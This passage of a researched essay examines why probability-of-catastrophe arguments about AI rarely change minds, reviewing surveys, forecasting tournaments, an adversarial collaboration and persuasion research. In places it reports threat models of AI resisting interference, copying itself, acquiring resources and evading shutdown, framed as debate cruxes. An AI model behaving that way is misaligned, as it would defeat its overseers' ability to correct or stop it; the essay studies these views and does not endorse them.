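# Why probability arguments about AI catastrophe often fail to persuade, and what persuasion research has found

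## What a probability argument asks of its audience

Some researchers, company executives and campaigners think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Many of them make a probability argument, in which the speaker gives a numerical chance of such a catastrophe, such as 1%, 10% or 50%, and concludes that a chance of that size is reason enough for the listener to act. Informally, people who follow the subject call their own estimate their p(doom), short for "probability of doom", though "doom" may mean extinction to one person and the loss of human control to another.

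Many people hear probability arguments about AI catastrophe and don't change their minds. They may be making a mistake, or they may be responding sensibly to a weak argument or an untrustworthy speaker. Which it is depends on what the argument requires of them.

### The expected-loss argument

In its barest form the argument is a multiplication. About 8 billion people are alive. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of them, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. A disaster that was certain to kill 80 million people would deserve an enormous effort to prevent, so the 1% risk deserves one too. ("Expected" here means an average weighted by chances. Nobody is predicting 80 million deaths. On the stated numbers there are 99 chances in 100 that nobody dies and one in 100 that everybody does.)

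The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does the same calculation in money. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they weigh safety policies. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones's main calculation counts only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, whatever they think about future generations.

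A warning can also leave out the probability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a one-sentence statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and many others, that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so people who disagree widely about the odds could all sign it.

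### What the listener has to accept

To get from "1%" to "we should make a large effort", a listener has to accept roughly five things:

1. The catastrophe is a definite enough event to have a probability.
2. The number means something.
3. The speaker's number, or something near it, should become the listener's own.
4. Chance multiplied by loss is the right guide to how much the risk matters.
5. The proposed action would reduce the risk by enough to be worth its cost.

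A listener who rejects any one of these can stop there, with no need for a view on the others.

The event itself is hard to define. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction is a useful concept but leaves out outcomes that worry analysts at least as much, in which people survive but things go about as badly. She considers several ways of defining the wider category. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, asked respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone could consistently answer 40% to that question and 5% to one about extinction in the world as it is. The multiplication by 8 billion also only works for extinction, because disempowerment has no obvious death toll.

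An insurer can check a 1% chance of a car accident against records of many cars, but nobody can do this for a catastrophe that would happen only once. The number has to be a credence, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) called even the most sophisticated analyses of technological hazards "exercises in disciplined guesswork", and the analysts he had in mind usually had observational data to start from. Some guesses are still better than others, but nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a listener who hears "10%" as a measurement will want to know who measured it.

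Even if the number means something, it is still the speaker's estimate, and a listener who wants to defer to someone has to decide whose estimate to accept. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a version of the question above, and their median answer was 5%. Among the people Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard before a talk about AI killing everyone, the median was about 50%. These people had chosen to attend the talk, and the two surveys worded the question differently, so the gap is less surprising than it looks.

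People can understand the rule of multiplying chance by loss but decline to follow it. Fischhoff recounts that one of the earliest results in risk perception research was that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is. One possible reason is that laypeople give more weight to the potential for catastrophe. That should, if anything, make them more receptive to warnings about extinction. But philosophers also dispute whether anyone should act on very small probabilities of very large losses.

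The rule also doesn't specify what to count as the loss. *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two hypothetical viruses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating and spreading among humans. The first would kill 7 billion people at once and then 10 million a year for a thousand years, or 17 billion in total, so its expected deaths are 17 million. The second would kill all 8 billion people alive, so its expected deaths are 8 million. If only deaths matter, a government has more reason to guard against the first virus, even though it leaves survivors and the second ends humanity.

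That leaves the question of whether action would help, which the bare argument skips and Jones doesn't. If *s* is the share of GDP that a society should spend on reducing the risk, his condition is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the probability of extinction falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses values he considers cautious: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life (the $10 million, expressed in years of average consumption). Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so a society should spend about that share of its GDP. With the same 1% risk and much more optimistic assumptions about what the money would achieve, his full model gives 15.8%. Because the terms are multiplied, a listener who fully accepts the 1% risk gets only a tenth of the 1.8% if they think spending would be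 a tenth as effective as Jones's cautious figure, and zero if they think it would achieve nothing. Jones also finds that mitigation isn't worth paying for in some scenarios, essentially those with a low risk and an ineffective way of reducing it.

### What earlier risk communicators learned

Companies and public agencies learned over decades that a correct number doesn't settle an argument. Fischhoff, a risk researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed twenty years of their attempts to communicate about risk and described seven strategies, each of which its users hoped would be enough.

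The experts first thought they only had to get the numbers right, so they talked to nobody. When their silence made people suspicious, they told people the numbers, often much as the analysts had produced them. Some listeners were confused and added uncertainty of their own, while others were suspicious and moved the estimates up or down to correct for the bias they assumed was there. So the experts tried explaining what they meant by the numbers. Next they pointed out that people had accepted similar risks in the past, and then they argued that the technology was a good deal for the public. After that they learned to treat people nicely. The last strategy was to make the public partners, for instance by inviting a factory's neighbours onto a standing advisory committee and asking them early what they knew and what bothered them.

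Fischhoff ends his list with "All of the above" because he thinks each stage builds on the earlier ones, so a partnership still needs correct numbers. He calls the history "quite speculative", since nobody had documented it systematically. It is best read as an experienced practitioner's account, not a test of whether partnership changes more minds.

Giving a bare p(doom) is a case of telling people the numbers. Jones opens with a comparison close to the appeal to risks that people have already faced: Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a Covid mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Fischhoff thought that little follows from most such comparisons, because people weigh risks together with their benefits, and Jones concedes that there is little sense that the 4% was optimal. Unlike the companies in Fischhoff's history, which mostly wanted to calm people down, people who warn about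 AI want to alarm them, so a suspicious listener will presumably assume that the risk is lower than stated, not higher.

Fischhoff also noticed that people sometimes have no use for an estimate and want to know how the dangerous process works. He and his colleagues developed the mental models approach for this. They diagram scientists' understanding of the factors that create and control a hazard. Then they interview people about how they think the hazard works, compare the answers with the diagram, and write messages that fill the gaps and correct the mistakes. Someone who can't see how a computer program could kill anybody learns very little from hearing that the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

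### What counts as a changed mind

A probability argument can affect a listener in several ways. Her credence may change, for example from 2% to 10%. Her concern, meaning how much the prospect worries her, may change. She may give the issue more salience, ranking it higher among the problems she thinks matter, or come to support a policy such as a licensing law. Or she may act, by giving money, writing to a legislator or changing jobs.

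None of these guarantees the next. A person can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still consider it less important than the cost of rent. Another can sign a petition because a friend asked, without changing her estimate of the risk.

Which of these a survey measures depends on how its questions are worded. Kestin and Soares asked for a probability and, separately, for agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Before the talk, 73% of their respondents strongly agreed with the sentence, and afterwards 85% did, although 61% gave the same probability both times. Agreement with the sentence is also a weak measure of salience, because respondents can agree that AI should be *a* global priority and say the same about a dozen other things without having to rank them.

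### How far a belief should move

For credence, at least, there is a standard against which to judge a change. Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should have after new evidence, and it is simplest when written in odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person assigns to the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

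Suppose a listener's prior for an AI catastrophe is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and she learns that a group of eminent scientists has signed a warning. She thinks there was a 60% chance of their signing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her new odds are 3 to 49, and her credence is 3/52, or about 6%. Her neighbour shares her prior and her 60% estimate, but he thinks scientists sign alarming letters easily and puts the chance of their signing at 50% even if no catastrophe is coming. His ratio is 1.2, and he ends up at 2.4%. Both followed Bayes' rule correctly, though an observer would say the letter failed to persuade him. If either of them is wrong, the mistake is in the prior or in the view of how scientists behave, and it can't be detected from the small size of his shift.

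The rule helps to distinguish between different kinds of people who don't already agree. Uninformed people haven't met the argument, so hearing it gives them new evidence and may move them a good deal. Indifferent people may accept the number but not care much. Their credence needs no correcting, though the low priority they give the issue may need explaining. Informed sceptics have already given the argument the weight they think it deserves, so hearing it again should hardly move them. Some have good reasons for their scepticism. Others may be engaged in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome to oneself or one's group. The same explanation may not fit all of these people.

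### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard tool is the randomised survey experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message or something else (or nothing), ask everyone the same questions, and compare the groups' average answers. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, set out the conditions under which the difference is an unbiased estimate of the message's average effect: the randomisation worked, one participant's message doesn't influence another's answers, and people don't drop out of one group for reasons that wouldn't make them drop out of the other. In one experiment they repeated, they told some participants that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget and tested whether those participants supported more foreign aid.

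An experiment like this can show that the message caused the difference, but not that it would work on people who are free to scroll past it. If the researchers ask only once, after the message, they can't see which individuals changed their views, and random variation tends to hide small effects.

Asking people for their views both before and after the argument, within the same experiment, reduces noise. To detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 1,000 people if they ask once and between 200 and 600 if they ask twice. Researchers worried that people who had just given an answer would stick to it or guess what the study was about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once. Jordan and colleagues, with 13,163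 participants, found that asking twice slightly shrinks the measured effect, but they still recommend it for most purposes.

The Harvard study is much weaker evidence because it is a before-and-after survey with no comparison group. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this doesn't mean it rose 20 points, because respondents were choosing among seven ranges. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered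 it.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. It compares two hypotheses about the 35 people who changed their answer: that each had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, which is the proportion who did, or that moves up and down were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that answers shifted upwards, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and it doesn't show what caused the shift. The arguments may have caused it, but Kestin and Soares mention that people may also have felt they ought to report a higher number after a talk like that. A second audience that heard a lecture on something else would have helped to separate these explanations.

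Both designs usually survey people minutes after they have heard the message. To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers have to survey the same people again weeks later, and some won't reply. If those who found the message silly are the most likely to skip the second survey, the effect will look more durable than it is. Researchers also have to resurvey the comparison group, since a few weeks of news about AI can change people's answers whether or not they heard the message.

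## How far arguments for AI risk have moved the people who heard them

Researchers have recorded people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI before and after a minute of reading an argument about it, an hour of listening to someone defend the argument, or months of debating it with people who disagree. Most people's estimates changed little, and some of those that changed went down.

### A paragraph of text and an hour of talk

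Nathan Young and a colleague wrote up the arguments for AI risk for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the "small and scrappy poll" they ran to find out. They surveyed around 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

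In the main round, 65% gave the same probability both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The mean rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). Estimates were fairly high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. If 500 people answered, about 100 went up and 75 went down. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the round is weak evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate.

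One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the risk, but third for how compelling people found it. Average ratings for all eleven fell between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. How compelling people found an argument had little to do with whether it gave them a reason to expect a catastrophe.

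Some of the movement was probably noise. It is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice, and people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button. People who used the buttons also started with substantially lower estimates, perhaps because seeing "under 1%" and "1–5%" among the options made a low answer seem respectable.

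In the first round, the wiki's counterarguments appeared underneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Forty people is a small sample, and each round had different participants, but chance alone would rarely produce a split of 21 to 7. People who lowered their estimates after reading both sides gave the rebuttals more weight than the arguments. They may have found the rebuttals more convincing, or they may simply have learned that informed people dispute the risk.

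The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AIs as a new kind of agent, such as a second intelligent species, did less well. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, even though people who warn about AI often use it. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the text said experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, so someone who had just answered 11% or 24% might have deferred to the experts by lowering their estimate. The ranking is uncertain because each argument had only about 45 readers, if the groups were the same size.

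The same reader suggested adding a reply after each counterargument. The Harvard event came closer to that, because Soares was there to answer the objections that Kestin raised. A third of the 89 people who completed both surveys (33%) raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. How much they moved depended on how much they had already heard:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Mean shift |
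|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates didn't rise more just because they had more room to rise. Bayes' rule would produce roughly this pattern, but there are less flattering explanations. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just found the talk persuasive might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little. Newcomers may also feel more pressure to agree with a speaker. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to weigh points raised in the conversation, such as whether language models are easier to align with human values because they learn from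 human writing. But only two experts changed their estimates, which is too few to tell why.

Attendees also became surer of their answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little beforehand. People who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that these people had really changed their minds. But a good speaker can make an audience feel surer even if the argument is unsound.

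The setting was very favorable to the argument. Before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The speaker and his questioner also ran the survey. Forty people answered only the first set of questions, and they may have been the ones the talk didn't impress. Even so, most respondents picked the same range after the talk as before, although the ranges were up to 20 points wide, so some smaller shifts would not have shown up.

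### Months of argument among informed people

An hour may be too short to change the mind of someone with a considered opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which 169 forecasters took part over four months in 2022. Some were experts on particular threats, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurately forecasting short-run world events. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave anyone with a good argument a reason to share it.

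The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI-caused catastrophe, a wider category, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for the other extinction risks, but the gap was much wider for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

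They think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

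The extreme long-run forecasts aren't much evidence for this, because someone who honestly thinks AI will be harmless until it is very capable, and deadly afterwards, would produce the same pattern. Overestimating what everyone else believes is harder to explain as honest reasoning about AI, and it suggests that some of these people had spent a lot of time with others who agreed with them. People on both sides can search for confirmation, and the superforecasters, whose forecast was 0.38%, were no more likely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast about 2100.

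Critics of the tournament had simpler explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and couldn't absorb them while working through a dozen other questions. One commentator wrote that team discussion dwindled. A participant admitted being unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. He also said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers.

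So the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would bring those views closer together. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Risk Analysis* published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

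The organisers chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also chose eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics read recommended writings on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views.

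Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

After two months of argument, the median sceptic had raised their estimate by as much as Bayes' rule would prescribe for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Raising it to 20% would take evidence with a ratio of about 250.

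Even these small movements weren't all due to the debate. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were starting to respond to AI, in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typo. The group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while its median rose. This study had no comparison group either, so nobody can tell how much the discussions contributed.

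Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different outlooks that went beyond AI.

At the end, the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, to check whether the groups understood each other. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to be extinct by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same arguments for the sceptics' side. For their own side, they cited the speed of AI progress, the lack of any known way to make an AI reliably want what people want, and commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless. They also cited instrumental convergence, the idea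 that an AI would seek resources and resist interference whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. The sceptics gave most of these arguments when describing the concerned side's case.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a failure to understand, which seems fair. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out one of its arguments, that survival would also require many things to go right. This argument has the same form as the sceptics' own first argument but points to the opposite conclusion, which makes the omission awkward. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

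When the sceptics described the other side's case, they said one of the best reasons for concern was that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants themselves mentioned this much less. This precautionary argument is close to the expected-loss argument, and the sceptics accepted it as a good one while keeping their estimates near 0.1%. They could consistently do both, because the argument is about how to act on a given probability and doesn't raise it.

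When scholars on opposite sides of questions other than AI risk work together, they often change their minds a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had done so, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of them had run studies that showed when each side's theory held, but nobody can run such a study on events in 2100.

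### Whether the forecasts so far favour either side

A record of correct predictions might settle the matter if argument can't. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also did better than either group had expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four results, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

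On climate technology, though, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. Experts in both fields, presumably different people, predicted faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

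Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change, or that of predicting that current trends would continue. People who had forecast the short run well were no more or less likely than the rest to think AI extinction probable. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy is so far limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe. A sceptic who learns that the superforecasters were badly wrong about the Olympiad has some reason to expect faster progress, but would need another reason to think that faster progress leads to extinction.

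### What would close the gap

Participants in the adversarial collaboration also spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. Most of these questions had to be answerable by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 resulting questions and about an hour on each of four more.

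For every question a participant gave two numbers: the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers then worked out what that person's estimate would have to be if the answer was no. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary Alice. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If it does, she will go up to 28%. For her present 20% to make sense, she must go down to 15.7% if it doesn't, because

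0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

The question's value to Alice is roughly the size of the move she can expect. She has a 35% chance of moving by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving by 4.3, which makes about 5.6 points on average. An event that would terrify her but that she thinks almost impossible scores low, and so does a likely event that would leave her estimate alone. (The real scores use logarithms, because Rosenberg and colleagues think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.)

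A separate score measures how far the answer would bring two people together. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues scored it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The middle pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, gave these estimates of existential catastrophe:

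| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The organisers combined these into 22.17% by taking the geometric mean of the two odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, which is 1.22 points, or 5.35%, less than the present gap. The small discrepancy seems to come from their logarithmic scoring. By either calculation, one of the best questions that 22 well-prepared people could find in two months would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

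Blake's view hardly changes whatever the testers find. If they find nothing, Yael becomes less worried, which accounts for nearly all the convergence. If they do find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried and the two disagree more than before.

Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40% respectively. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the boom will happen, so by 2030 they will almost entirely agree. The real participants disagreed about what an event would mean as well as whether it would happen. If testers found dangerous abilities in AI systems, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant would put it at 25%.

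Arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% but thinks there is a 20% chance that some discovery will raise her estimate to 1%. Then her estimate should already be at least 0.2%. At 0.1%, she can consistently think there is at most a 10% chance that she will end up at 1% or higher. She may still change her mind a lot, but only because of something she doesn't expect.

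The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments and more on demonstrations. The median sceptic gave the discovery by METR a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If AIs killed people in two separate events, the second worse than the first, that estimate would be 1.3%. If by 2030 there was a theoretical solution to the problem of giving AIs the right goals, and most people who had thought about it carefully expected it to work, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

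Demonstrations would therefore raise the sceptics' estimates by a large proportion but leave them far below where the concerned group started. These are only people's predictions about themselves, many made in ten minutes. Someone watching AIs kill people on the news might react more strongly than she expected, or might find a reason why the incident doesn't count. People can also interpret the same question differently. A worried person who is told that "an AI resisted being shut down" may picture governments struggling to stop it, while a sceptic may picture a technicality.

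Several favourite topics of public debate were not cruxes for the median member of either group. These were whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year up to 2030, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether Republicans and Democrats would divide over the issue.

Among questions due by 2030, the one that mattered most to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't respond at all to a change in those researchers' views, while the concerned group would respond somewhat to a change in the superforecasters'. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest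 that participants trust their peers' judgement, and would assume that something important had come to light if those peers changed their minds. They think this is more likely than participants simply wanting to agree with their peers.

### Where the two sides part

The groups disagreed less about risk in the distant future than about risk by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a broader set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group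 and 2450 among the sceptics.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The groups also differed over how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their disagreement goes beyond whether a few people would survive somewhere remote, since the concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

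Some sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. Raising such a person's estimate would make little practical difference, so an advocate who spends months trying could discuss what to do about the risk instead. These sceptics may not be typical, though, since all of them had agreed to spend weeks thinking about global catastrophe.

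The two groups based their forecasts on different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so extinction within decades would need an extraordinary explanation. The concerned group began from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

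Rosenberg and colleagues treat this last difference as one of general outlook, but readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary weren't sure. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trusted long arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Another thought that they needed such arguments because they expected a break with the past and had to explain why, which takes several steps, whereas people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past as evidence. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because the participants debated only AI.

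*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) reached similar conclusions by analysing people who never debated each other. The researchers used AI language models to break down arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models sorted the premises of each argument into five kinds: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral, for a total of 209. The researchers then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and, in the pairs that contradicted each other, looked for the premises where the two arguments first diverged.

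About 40.1% of these root disagreements were over cause and effect, 25.7% over forecasts, 19.0% over present facts and 11.1% over values. Present facts made up 38.6% of all the premises in these arguments, about twice their share of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up only 10.7% of the premises, less than half their share of the root disagreements.

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible in the long run. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AIs could contain a badly behaved one before it did permanent damage. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies,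 in effect, that this record includes only disasters that people survived and could learn from.

Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate over existential risk from AI as design versus emergence. Optimists argue that people build AI, so they can anticipate what it will do and correct it, and that nothing gives it the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists think abilities and failures will emerge that nobody can fully foresee.

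If this is right, much of a typical warning addresses points that the other side already accepts. A speaker who lists the latest feats of AI models is mostly supplying undisputed facts, and one who dwells on how terrible extinction would be is defending a value judgement that LeCun shares. Giving a bare probability doesn't help either, because the disagreement is over the causal story that leads to that number.

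The percentages deserve some caution because they describe what guests said on one podcast, which may differ from what they privately think. Many of the guests were scientists or technologists, so the general public may well disagree about different things. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but language models also decided which premises clashed and how, which is a harder judgement. The finding that values play little part in the disagreements does have independent support. Koçak and colleagues point out that participants in the adversarial collaboration had two months for moral differences to emerge, and still disagreed mainly about how the world works.

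In the full set of podcast arguments, speakers also left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions, so the models had to infer it. Speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts, but only about two-thirds of their causal claims.

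## How people judge a small chance of a very large loss

A listener who accepts both the causal story and the probability still has to decide how much a 1% chance of catastrophe should matter. If she multiplies chance by loss, it should matter a hundredth as much as a certain catastrophe. People in experiments seldom weigh unlikely losses this way. Depending on the study, they give a small chance too much weight, ignore it completely, or hardly care whether it is 1% or 99%.

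### The weight people give to a stated chance

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1979, replaces the probability of each outcome with a "decision weight", inferred from the choices people make. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula for the weight that people give to a loss with probability *p*:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69

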